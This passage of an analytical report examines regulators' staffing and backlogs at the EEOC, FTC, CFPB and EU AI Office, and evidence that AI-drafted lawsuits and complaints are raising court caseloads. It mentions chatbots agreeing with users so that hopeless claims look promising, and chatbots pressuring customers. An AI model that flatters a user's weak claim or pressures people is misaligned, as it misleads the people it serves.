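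| Regulator | Staff | Cases waiting | New enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC | 1,809 (October 2025) | 49,807 discrimination charges | 94 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025 |
| FTC | 1,100 full-time posts in the 2026 budget | Not applicable, since it need not decide each report | 49 consumer protection complaints in fiscal year 2025 |
| CFPB | 1,174 (March 2026) | About 17,100 complaints that staff must route by hand (June 2026) | 2 investigations from February 2025 to January 2026 |
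| EU AI Office | More than 140 (2026) | Complaints channel opened in August 2026 | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

The number of FTC positions comes from *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The last two columns cover very different kinds of work, so a simple ranking by cases per employee would be misleading.

### More closed cases from fewer people

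The EEOC closed 90,743 charges (formal complaints of discrimination) in fiscal year 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, while its staff shrank. It received 88,201 charges that year. According to the EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), it had the equivalent of 2,027 full-time employees over the year, so it closed about 45 charges per employee. The load per investigator is higher, because the staff total includes trial lawyers, managers and people who handle complaints from federal employees.

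The EEOC's backlog of discrimination charges fell by 4 per cent, to 49,807, which by Little's law implies that a charge stays open for six to seven months on average. State and local agencies also handle charges under agreements with the EEOC. Their backlog grew by 2,105 to 63,974, which implies an average of about nineteen months, and the combined backlog fell by only 168 charges. The state and local backlog grew even though those agencies closed more charges than they received, possibly because of transfers between agencies or a change in counting.

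Some of the waiting may also happen before a worker files a charge, and a worker who gives up at that stage never enters the backlog. Inquiries to the EEOC's field offices rose by 8.7 per cent in 2025, to nearly 270,000, but the number of charges stayed flat, so charges per 100 inquiries fell from 36 in 2024 to 33 in 2025. The agency interviews people before they file, and AFGE, a union of federal employees that campaigns against the cuts, reports that the appointment calendars are full. Waits for interviews may have contributed to the fall, though more of the inquiries may also have been hopeless.

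The EEOC forecasts that it will close 100,005 charges in 2027 with 1,850 full-time employees. That would be 54 per employee, a fifth more than in 2025, and would reduce the backlog to 32,735. The EEOC assumes that workers will file as many charges in 2026 and 2027 as they did in 2025. If charges grew by 8.7 per cent a year, as inquiries did, closing the same number of charges would leave a backlog of about 56,400, higher than before the cuts. AI-drafted complaints could easily cause that much growth.

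It is harder to tell whether investigators now spend less time on each charge. In 2025, 17.5 per cent of closed charges ended in a settlement or another result in the worker's favour. The rest may have been weak, or investigators may have missed good ones. The percentage does not separate charges rejected after a thorough inquiry from those rejected after a quick look.

The amounts recovered are also inconclusive evidence of quality. The EEOC's total recoveries fell from $700 million to $660 million, and it filed fewer lawsuits than the year before, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The EEOC's Annual Reports Reflect Its Priorities and Set Future Expectations* (2026). But the amount it recovered without going to court rose by 12 per cent to a record $528 million, for 13,351 people. Independent reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of closed files to find out whether quality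 had changed.

Staff numbers also don't explain all of the drop in lawsuits. The EEOC's governing commission lost its quorum in January 2025 and did not regain it that fiscal year. Without a quorum, the agency could file routine lawsuits but not "systemic" ones, which challenge practices affecting a whole company or industry. It filed all six of that fiscal year's systemic lawsuits in the first four months. A biased hiring tool that screens thousands of applicants would probably require a systemic lawsuit, which the agency could not have filed without a quorum even if it had more investigators.

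### How agencies choose their cases

The EEOC must accept every valid charge, but it can choose which ones to take to court. In 2025 it filed about one lawsuit for every 965 charges it closed. American law gives agencies wide freedom to make such choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce.

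The court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether its staff could do more good elsewhere. Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency which violations it must pursue. The court also left open what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its legal duties. European data protection authorities have much less freedom. Austria's authority, for example, tried unsuccessfully to cap the number of complaints per person.

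The FTC relies heavily on its discretion over which cases to bring. Its database received more than 9.2 million reports of fraud, identity theft and unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. That year it filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine in its own administrative system, or one for about every 188,000 reports. Its budget has 583 full-time posts for consumer protection, about twelve for each new case, whereas the EEOC closes 45 charges per employee.

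The FTC's lower case count does not make its staff less productive than the EEOC's. Many EEOC charges end in mediation, while an FTC lawsuit may take years and affect millions of customers. Even an agency that brings very few cases can change how a large company behaves. The FTC's settlement with Amazon, over subscriptions that people had not knowingly agreed to, provides for $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty.

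The FTC uses individual reports mainly as leads. According to its *Data Quality Appendix*, one of its performance measures is the percentage of consumer protection actions that target a company or person named in the reports. If chatbots doubled the number of reports, the agency would not be required to make twice as many decisions. It would still have to find the useful reports, though, and many similar or invented complaints could make a small problem look like a big one.

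The agency also looks for companies whose services many wrongdoers depend on. Suing scammers abroad is slow and expensive, so it has turned to payment processors that serve them and have a presence in the United States. Paddle, a British payment company, agreed to pay $5 million and to stop processing payments for telemarketers selling technical support. Acting against an AI developer instead of each of its customers is the same strategy.

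The AI cases that the FTC highlights for 2025 concern false advertising. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy. Investigators can prove such a case by comparing an advertisement with a test. Showing that a lender's model treats two similar customers differently takes more data and more specialised staff. The FTC's budget provides for only 71 posts in privacy and identity protection, according to MLex (2026).

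Some FTC cases also take more work than they used to. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could no longer use the legal provision it had relied on for decades to win refunds in federal court. If a company deceives customers without breaking a specific FTC rule, the agency now has to win an administrative case and then sue for the money in court. Gould describes this route as resource-intensive. Hiring would help with the extra work, but only Congress can restore the shorter route.

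### Staff without cases at the CFPB

The CFPB's acting director ordered a halt to enforcement on 3 February 2025, before most of the staff had left, and within a week employees had instructions to do no work at all. Some activities resumed in March. The bureau opened two investigations in the following months, although its enforcement division still had 137 people in March 2026. Those staff also had older cases to handle, but a shortage of investigators cannot explain so few new investigations.

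The bureau then used its small caseload as a reason to cut staff. In a document quoted by Government Executive (2026), it argued that the "number and scope" of the investigations its leadership had approved did not require the current enforcement staff. Employees told the outlet that the planned staffing figures seemed arbitrary. The bureau decided to investigate less before it moved to cut staff. A researcher who compared only staff and case numbers might miss this and conclude that too few investigators had led to too few investigations.

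In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the cap on what the CFPB can draw from the Federal Reserve, to $466.8 million for 2026. The bureau had budgeted $526.4 million for pay alone in 2025, and Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, writes that obeying the cap without reducing the workforce is mathematically impossible. But by then about a third of the 1,723 budgeted posts were already empty. At the budgeted average cost per post, the remaining 1,174 employees would cost about $359 million, leaving $108 million for everything else. The cap alone therefore does not require the planned cut to 556 people, though it may well require some savings. Gradler also writes that the leadership's "discretionary priorities" drive the plan.

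Those cuts would fall hardest on supervision, which inspects banks and lenders and would keep 77 of its 350 employees. Enforcement would keep 50 of 137, and the division that handles complaints and financial education would keep 90 of 127. Inspections and investigations are more exposed because the law sets no minimum number of either, whereas it requires the bureau to run a complaints unit and answer consumers promptly. Yet inspectors can find errors that no customer has noticed. Within the complaints unit, the plan spares the team that handles complaints and cuts the teams that check quality and monitor companies, though some of those posts are vacant. The bureau might forward complaints as quickly as before but miss more of the useless replies that companies send.

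Marta might still get help under the bureau's new priorities, which include companies that supply false information to credit agencies. If a lender's model gave a woman a lower score because of her sex, she would have a harder time getting help. The bureau will not bring discrimination cases based solely on statistics, and having more investigators would not change that policy. When a model makes the decision, statistics may be the only evidence, because there is no loan officer whose remarks could reveal a motive.

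The size of the bureau's backlog depends partly on how backlog is defined. The bureau's system normally sends complaints to companies automatically, but it sent none between 11 and 27 February 2025 because the bureau had told the contractor to stop. Employees were under orders not to work and didn't discover the problem until 3 March. This contributed to a backlog of about 16,400 complaints that staff had to route by hand. In June 2026, when the backlog was about 17,100 complaints, the bureau adopted a formal definition that includes only those more than 30 days old. About 3,800 complaints met that definition.

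The new definition is defensible, since the larger figure includes complaints that arrived minutes before the count. But anyone comparing the two numbers across years would see a large improvement that never happened. Routing a complaint also doesn't resolve it, because the company still has to reply and the customer may get nothing.

### Skills and pay

The AI Office's 71 enforcement staff supervise far fewer organisations than the American agencies do. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But each investigation could be very demanding, because a developer facing a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover has a strong reason to contest the technical evidence and employs the people who know the model best.

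The EU's AI Office has difficulty hiring technical staff. Its 2025 job advertisements offered salaries between about $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk group that funds Transformer's publisher. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as enforcement began in August 2026.

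Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of AI, hired faster. It had about 250 employees in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two people from the AI Office had moved there. However, the institute is not a regulator and has no AI law to enforce. Its success suggests that governments can attract AI experts if they relax their hiring rules, but those experts may not want to do regulatory work such as handling complaints.

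Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the AI Office to have at least 200 people in its compliance and safety units. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both numbers are well above the 111 or so people that the two enforcement units would have after next year's hiring. But both estimates were made before there was any record of enforcement, and nobody yet knows how many hours a typical investigation takes.

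American agencies have tried to manage with cheaper or fewer specialists. The FTC is hiring more paralegals to support its lawyers, and it now asks teams to justify paying an outside expert witness when one of its own economists might do. These are sensible savings, but a paralegal can only organise the evidence about a hiring algorithm, and someone else still has to understand it. The EEOC's inspector general lists AI among the agency's three main management challenges, together with staffing and old technology.

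National authorities will deal with most other AI systems in the EU. The main rules for standalone high-risk systems, including software that assesses whether people can repay a loan, will apply only from December 2027. Until then, a European in Marta's position has to rely on older laws, such as data protection law. The European Commission notes that enforcement will depend on governments designating these authorities and giving them adequate resources. The delay gives the authorities over a year to recruit, but the Commission itself has struggled to hire in the same labour market.

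India's Central Consumer Protection Authority has started to act against misleading design before individual customers prove harm. It has banned certain "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate choices) and recently took action over default settings on a digital platform. Kumar and colleagues suggest revisiting those rules to cover AI, such as chatbots that pressure customers. They also want India's AI Safety Institute to build up the technical skills of the consumer forums that hear individual complaints. Acting before customers complain requires people who can recognise a harmful design themselves.

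## Court records on lawsuits drafted with AI

American federal courts record when each civil case began, when and how it ended, and whether each side had a lawyer. Researchers can also read many of the complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. With these records, they can test whether chatbots are adding to caseloads, which is hardly possible with the regulators' statistics.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since fiscal year 2005. They focused on self-represented litigants, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer ("pro se" in US courts), because a tool that drafts legal documents helps them most. They excluded prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and mass litigation. One mass litigation in 2020 brought a single Florida district 196,000 self-represented filings, over 1,400 times its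 usual number.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of these cases involved somebody without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4 per cent in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. Federal courts received 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022. The number grew by 15 per cent in 2024 and by 32 per cent in 2025.

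The second of those rates is above the 10 to 27 per cent a year that Naito considered plausible for AI-assisted submissions, but it applies to only a sixth of the civil caseload. Total civil filings were 14 per cent above their earlier average. It is too early to tell whether growth will level off, but *The New Pro Se*, which covers 2.8 million filings, found no sign of this by September 2025. Before ChatGPT's release, the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, and afterwards it rose by three points a year.

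Nearly all of the growth in self-represented cases comes from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 39,167 cases in 2025, about twice the 2015–2022 average, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. Cases with lawyers also increased, making up about two fifths of the growth in civil filings, so people giving up their lawyers cannot explain the surge unless other clients replaced them. Much of the surge probably consists of lawsuits that nobody would have filed before.

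### How AI could change the decision to sue

Shah and Levy explain the rise with a model of one person's choice. Suppose Marta could sue her bank in an American federal court. With a lawyer she would win $6,000 on average, and alone she would win $3,000 on average, but doing the work herself would cost her time and worry worth $4,000. The value to her of having a lawyer, V, is the extra payout plus the effort she is spared:

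V = $6,000 − $3,000 + $4,000 = $7,000.

If a lawyer charges $5,000, she hires one and comes out $1,000 ahead. If lawyers charge $8,000, she would lose money with or without one, so she doesn't sue. If a chatbot reduces the cost of her own effort to $1,000, V drops to $4,000 and suing alone leaves her $2,000 ahead on average. She then sues alone at either price, though without the chatbot she would have hired a lawyer at $5,000 and not sued at all at $8,000.

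Now take everyone with a claim of the same type who would sue anyway. Those whose V is below the lawyer's price, p, go without a lawyer, and F(p) is their share. If AI lowers everybody's V by an amount a, the self-represented share rises by

F(p + a) − F(p) ≈ a × f(p),

where f(p) measures how many people were close to the borderline. New litigants come on top of this. The model predicts the largest increases in types of case where many people already managed without a lawyer.

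To check this, Shah and Levy split 86 case types into two groups by how common self-representation was before AI. The "simple" group includes civil rights (51 per cent self-represented), foreclosure (31 per cent) and employment discrimination (18 per cent). The "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance, all at 5 per cent or less. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one. More of the simple cases also suit a chatbot, since official complaint templates exist for 63 per cent of simple cases and none of the complex ones.

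An economic downturn could produce a similar pattern, which weakens the test. In the model, a lawyer's fee that becomes harder to afford has the same effect on the self-represented share as an equal fall in V. But a change in affordability alone would reduce the number of cases with lawyers, and that number did not fall.

Vermont provides more direct evidence of how people use AI to sue. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide their overdue applications. Online guides explained how to file, and one author had Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition, paid a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it and recommended doing the same. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share for that year by only half a percentage point.

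The example still matters for capacity because one institution's backlog created cases for another. It also shows that a "complex" case can become simple. In the category that includes these petitions, only 6 per cent of litigants represented themselves until someone published instructions for filing them.

### Economic hardship and weaker enforcement

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of courts without AI. Shah and Levy say that the pattern is hard to explain without AI, but that they do not identify a causal effect. In their conclusion, they are less careful and call the increase "technology-driven".

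Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked the economy. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Self-represented filings had risen by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. The district figures support the argument, as more than a third of the 94 district courts had their busiest pre-AI year between 2010 and 2013. The earlier period was therefore less stable than Shah and Levy suggest.

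However, the recent rise is larger. In 2025, 80 of the 94 districts matched or exceeded their highest number from before AI. Georgetown Law also reasons that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer, but that would increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell. Hardship could still lead some people to sue, for example homeowners contesting a foreclosure. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fee was waived because they could not afford it dropped from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. There were so many more plaintiffs that the number with a waiver would still have risen by about 30 per cent. Poorer people therefore account for some of the surge, but not most of it.

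Georgetown Law's other explanation is that federal enforcement has retreated. By October 2025 the CFPB had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits. A customer whom no regulator will help may decide to sue alone. This explanation fits the growth in civil rights cases and the timing of the largest jump, in 2025, but not the rise that began in 2024. AI and weaker enforcement could also reinforce each other, since AI gives people a cheap way to sue over grievances that an agency would once have pursued.

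### Workload inside the courts

A case brought by someone without a lawyer often takes more of a court's time than its stakes suggest, because judges must read the complaint generously, work out what claim it might contain and often explain procedure that a lawyer would know.

Many recent cases are still open, which makes it difficult to measure whether such cases now take longer. Suppose half of all cases last six months and half last eighteen. Of the cases filed a year ago, only the short ones have ended, so the average for finished cases is six months, while the average for all cases is twelve. Shah and Levy, whose data end in December 2025, avoid this error by including only cases filed at least 180 days before that end date and calculating the share that ended within 180 days of filing.

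Self-represented cases filed in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 ended within 180 days about as often as those filed from 2015 to 2019. The results are similar for windows of 90 and 365 days, and for cases with lawyers. But the 365-day window excludes everything filed in 2025, so it could miss delays in slow cases from the peak of the surge.

The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed constant as the number of cases grew, so courts finished more of them within that time, rising from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. This is hard to reconcile with Shah and Levy's description of the system's throughput as fixed. Judges do not seem to have achieved the increase by delaying cases with lawyers. They may have had spare capacity, worked longer hours or spent less time on each case, but court records do not show which because they do not include judges' hours. If judges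 are spending less time on each case, the courts may already have exceeded their capacity.

If the number of self-represented cases filed each year rises by 79 per cent and their average duration stays the same, Little's law implies that the backlog of open cases will eventually rise by 79 per cent too.

Each self-represented case also generates more docket entries, the items that a court logs as a case proceeds, such as motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy counted these entries in the 54 districts for which they had full data, which handle about 80 per cent of self-represented cases outside prisons. The average number of entries in a case's first 180 days rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38 per cent. Together with the larger number of cases, this raised the total of these early entries per court by 158 per cent. The rise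 in the number of cases accounts for about two thirds of that growth, and the rise in entries per case accounts for the rest.

Cases with lawyers also gained entries, rising from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy suspect that lawyers use AI too. A change in how clerks record events could have a similar effect, but it would probably show up in every group. Self-represented cases rose from 16.4 entries to 24.3 in the simple group but stayed at about 19 in the complex group.

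A two-line scheduling notice and a forty-page motion each count as one entry, so 158 per cent more entries need not mean 158 per cent more work. The increase in work could be smaller if many of the new entries are routine, or larger if documents are also getting longer. Even so, the count is better evidence of a rising workload per case than Naito had.

### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found little sign of the weaker claims one would expect if suing became cheaper. Of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 per cent before AI and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent.

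Georgetown Law takes the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as a hint that AI may be helping people, but it leaves out dismissals. Losses and dismissals together fell from 79 to 76 per cent, a much smaller improvement than the losses alone suggest. A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was good either, since a company may pay a small sum to avoid the higher cost of defending itself.

*The New Pro Se* gives a less favourable picture. It scored complaints on three features that tend to distinguish AI text: sentences of more even length, more of the words that chatbots overuse, and a more varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share of freely written complaints that scored above the threshold rose by about 14 percentage points. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. Yet judges dismissed them more often,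 and 48 per cent ended before the defendant had answered, against 39 per cent of the others.

| | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | All self-represented cases, before and after AI | Complaints with and without signs of AI, all filed after ChatGPT's release |
| Case types | All except prisoner cases and mass litigation | Civil rights and "other statutory" cases not written on a court form |
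| Endings counted | Within 180 days of filing | Any time before the data end |
| Dismissed by a judge | 60 per cent before, 63 per cent after | 53.6 per cent without signs of AI, 61.1 per cent with them |

The two results are compatible. Flagged complaints made up 17.5 per cent of the completed cases in the second comparison. If they are 7.5 percentage points more likely to end in dismissal and nothing else changes, the overall dismissal rate rises by 1.3 points. Shah and Levy's figure rose by three points, so a group of weaker AI-drafted cases could easily be hidden in their average.

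The gap in outcomes between flagged and unflagged complaints may be overstated. Visible AI drafting became more common every year, so flagged complaints are newer on average. The newer cases that have already ended mostly ended quickly, often by dismissal. Comparing only cases that have had the same amount of time to finish, as Shah and Levy do, would remove this bias. *The New Pro Se* warns that many recent cases are still open, but its comparison of outcomes pools cases filed at different times since late 2022.

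Plaintiffs new to the sample filed 79 per cent of the flagged complaints and 70 per cent of the others, so inexperience could explain some of the dismissals. The score also mainly detects chatbot text pasted in with little editing. It would probably not flag a complaint by someone who used AI to find the right statute and then wrote in their own words.

*The New Pro Se* offers several explanations for why a more polished complaint might do worse. Federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and citations do not supply them. People may file more weak claims when drafting is easier, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a hopeless claim look promising. The study cannot distinguish among these explanations. Flagged and unflagged complaints show no significant difference in win rates, and wins are rare.

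The extra work will fall mainly on the first review only if most of the additional cases resemble the flagged ones. If they resemble the old ones, as in Shah and Levy's averages, courts will need more capacity at every stage, including hearings. Gizmodo reports that Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". It also cites a New York Times figure that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 per cent of their cases from 1998 to 2017. Such plaintiffs were therefore doing poorly before chatbots could draft a complaint, and the figure is not evidence that AI has made their claims worse.

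Some people who draft lawsuits with AI win. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT and advice from friends and court clerks, obtained an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in an international custody dispute.

### How many filings AI helped to write

Filing counts cannot show AI use, so Shah and Levy also ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged rose to 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the early 2026 share could be anywhere from 13 to 24 per cent from sampling error alone.

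The paper's main argument rests on the filing counts, and this sample includes lawyers' complaints. Georgetown Law mistakenly treats the sample as the paper's central data and assumes that all the complaints came from self-represented people. Lawyers, journalists and researchers supply many of the documents in the archive that Shah and Levy used, so it contains too few self-represented cases. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, 18 per cent is an underestimate.

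Georgetown Law's criticism of the detector is stronger. Shah and Levy chose Pangram because of a benchmark that included no legal text, from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). Detectors can also wrongly flag people who write English as a second language, and they can miss paraphrased AI text. Nobody could have written the complaints from before 2023 with ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged only one of them. This largely resolves the concern about false alarms, at least for the kinds of plaintiff in the archive.

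They do not show how much AI text the detector misses, which may be a great deal in specialised writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a newer version, Pangram 4, on mathematical proofs written by AI, and the detector recognised only about a third of them. Legal prose differs from mathematics, but it is also full of fixed phrases that give a detector little evidence of whether AI wrote the text.

Stanford researchers confirmed the problem for legal text in *Detection Objection*, a study of four state courts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The percentage a detector flags therefore means little unless somebody has tested those settings on similar documents.

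The researchers used nearly 1,000 filings as known examples of legal documents that AI had helped to write. The filings came from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, of cases in which judges had criticised a party for citing court decisions that do not exist. The researchers then estimated what share of new complaints resembled these filings more than they resembled complaints from before ChatGPT.

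Calibration helps because it can correct for how strict the detector is, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strict setting flags 60 per cent of known AI filings and 2 per cent of old human ones. If it flags 22 per cent of new complaints, AI helped with about 34 per cent of them, because 0.34 × 60 + 0.66 × 2 is about 22. A looser setting might flag 90 per cent of the AI filings, 20 per cent of the old ones and 44 per cent of the new ones. The estimate is again about 34 per cent, although the share of new complaints flagged has doubled.

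The calibrated estimate of the share of lawsuits drafted with AI in Santa Clara rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar level in San Francisco, with debt collection cases excluded in both counties. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints showed signs of AI. People who let invented citations through are probably careless users, so the method may miss those who edit more thoroughly.

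These percentages measure how people write complaints, not how many more they file. The share could reach 100 per cent without any extra cases if everyone who would have sued anyway used a chatbot. The percentages also don't measure the quality of the complaints. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve the complaints of people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about arguments that courts should not rely on even though they cite real cases.

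Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger in state and local courts, which handle more than 90 per cent of American cases. They reason that if people can sue without a lawyer in federal court, despite its $405 fee and stricter rules, they can do so more easily in state and local courts. But the effect could also be smaller there, because where filing was already cheap and simple, a chatbot removes less of an obstacle, and more of the people with a claim may have been suing already. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, state courts that do get a surge will be unevenly prepared, since resources vary greatly even within one state.

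### Invented citations and costs for opponents

Charlotin's database had 712 court decisions from around the world about AI-invented material, around 90 per cent of them written in 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Saxena (2026) reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that there were at least 1,000 briefs with fabricated citations by April 2026. That is very few compared with the roughly 248,000 civil cases American federal courts alone received in fiscal year 2025. However, these counts include only fabrications that somebody noticed, and they may miss false citations that a judge quietly ignored.

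Once judges know that a citation may be invented, they or their clerks have reason to look up every one, even in cases where all the citations are real. When they find a false one, they usually have to ask the person responsible for an explanation before imposing a penalty, which adds another small dispute to the case.

Lawyers cause much of the work that AI-drafted filings create for courts. New York judges dealt with false citations or quotations in at least 13 cases over about a year, and self-represented people were responsible in six of them (Bloomberg Law, *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers*, 2026). Prosecutors have made such mistakes too. A California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four criminal cases in Nevada County (Johnson, *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, 2026). Pfefferkorn notes in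 *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training for lawyers.

Opponents pay for some of the additional work, since they have to answer a complaint even if its citations are fake. In Lee's *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (2026), lawyers for mortgage companies describe a wave of self-represented lawsuits with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defence lawyers advise companies to assess each case early to control costs. These lawyers make money from such disputes and see only their clients' side, so their accounts are weak evidence of how many of these lawsuits there are.

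A court can sometimes shift the cost back to the filer. After finding fictitious citations in three filings, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Such orders are less useful against self-represented people with no money, and New York's judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers.

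Shah and Levy warn that plaintiffs can now sue government agencies more cheaply too, while each reply costs an agency as much as before. They say growth is greatest in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases. The evidence for benefits cases is weak, since their analysis puts Social Security disputes in the group that barely changed. *The New Pro Se* also found that the self-represented share fell in both Social Security and immigration cases. The number of self-represented immigration cases may still have grown, as it did in Vermont, if cases with lawyers grew faster.

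### Lawsuits about AI itself

Most of the lawsuits behind these figures probably do not involve harm from AI. Court statistics do not show how many do, because none of the 86 case types that Shah and Levy examined is specific to AI. Marta's lawsuit would probably count as a consumer credit case, and a novelist's lawsuit against an AI developer as a copyright case.

Searching judges' written opinions for mentions of AI would find some lawsuits about AI harms, but it would miss those that settle before a judge writes an opinion. It would also pick up opinions that mention AI only because somebody cited a case that AI had invented. A researcher would have to read the complaints to count these lawsuits properly.

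Even an accurate count of cases would not measure the courts' workload. One lawsuit over how a company trained its model, with experts and well-funded lawyers on both sides, could take more of a judge's time than hundreds of complaints that end before the defendant replies. Before AI, only about 5 per cent of copyright cases involved a self-represented litigant, and the rate of self-representation in complex types of case has hardly changed since.

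## Officials' reports of AI-driven complaints, claims and information requests

Few institutions publish records as detailed as those of the American federal courts. For most tribunals, councils and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints about companies or public bodies), the main evidence that AI is adding to caseloads comes from their staff. Staff read the letters, so they notice changes early, but they are less able to tell why someone decided to write.

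### A search through 2,288 public services

Schmitz and colleagues collected such reports from 12 countries, including Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be receiving more or longer requests because of AI, in fields such as benefits, tax, courts and regulatory complaints. The model then searched for evidence on nearly all of them, and a person checked every case before it entered the dataset.

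Each case had to meet three criteria. AI had to plausibly make requests easier, for example by writing a complaint that people could submit online. There had to be evidence of a change in requests, and rising numbers alone were not enough. The institution itself or a reputable outside source also had to attribute the change to AI. In total, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources, such as news outlets or professional journals, did so in the other 26. The largest group was courts and legal services, with 19 cases.

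The third test excluded the most services, so the dataset is largely a list of services where somebody has publicly blamed AI. It leaves out those whose staff never noticed or mentioned AI use, and it may include some whose staff blamed AI wrongly. It therefore cannot show what share of public services AI has affected, nor can it show that AI caused the surges, because it has no comparison with similar services that people approached without AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have annual figures, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT's release.

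Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge all this. They argue that the reports are still evidence, because otherwise officials in many countries and fields must have made the same mistake independently. But the mistakes would not be independent, because officials everywhere read similar news and see the same chatbot phrases, and many have to explain a backlog to whoever sets their budget. If one in twenty of the 2,288 services had a surge for unrelated reasons, that would be 114 services, more than the whole dataset contains. Many of them would probably be receiving letters with chatbot prose anyway.

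### Longer requests and more requests

Of the 84 services, 76 (90 per cent) received more complex requests, which often means longer ones, and 50 (60 per cent) received more requests. Both happened at 42 services, while 34 received more complex requests without a reported surge in numbers and only 8 received more requests of the usual kind.

Officials' reports are better evidence of AI's effect on the length of submissions than on their number. A caseworker who opens a 60-page complaint full of chatbot phrases and non-existent rulings can see the extra work and its probable cause. To know whether AI has increased the number of complaints, the caseworker would need to know how many of the senders would have complained without it.

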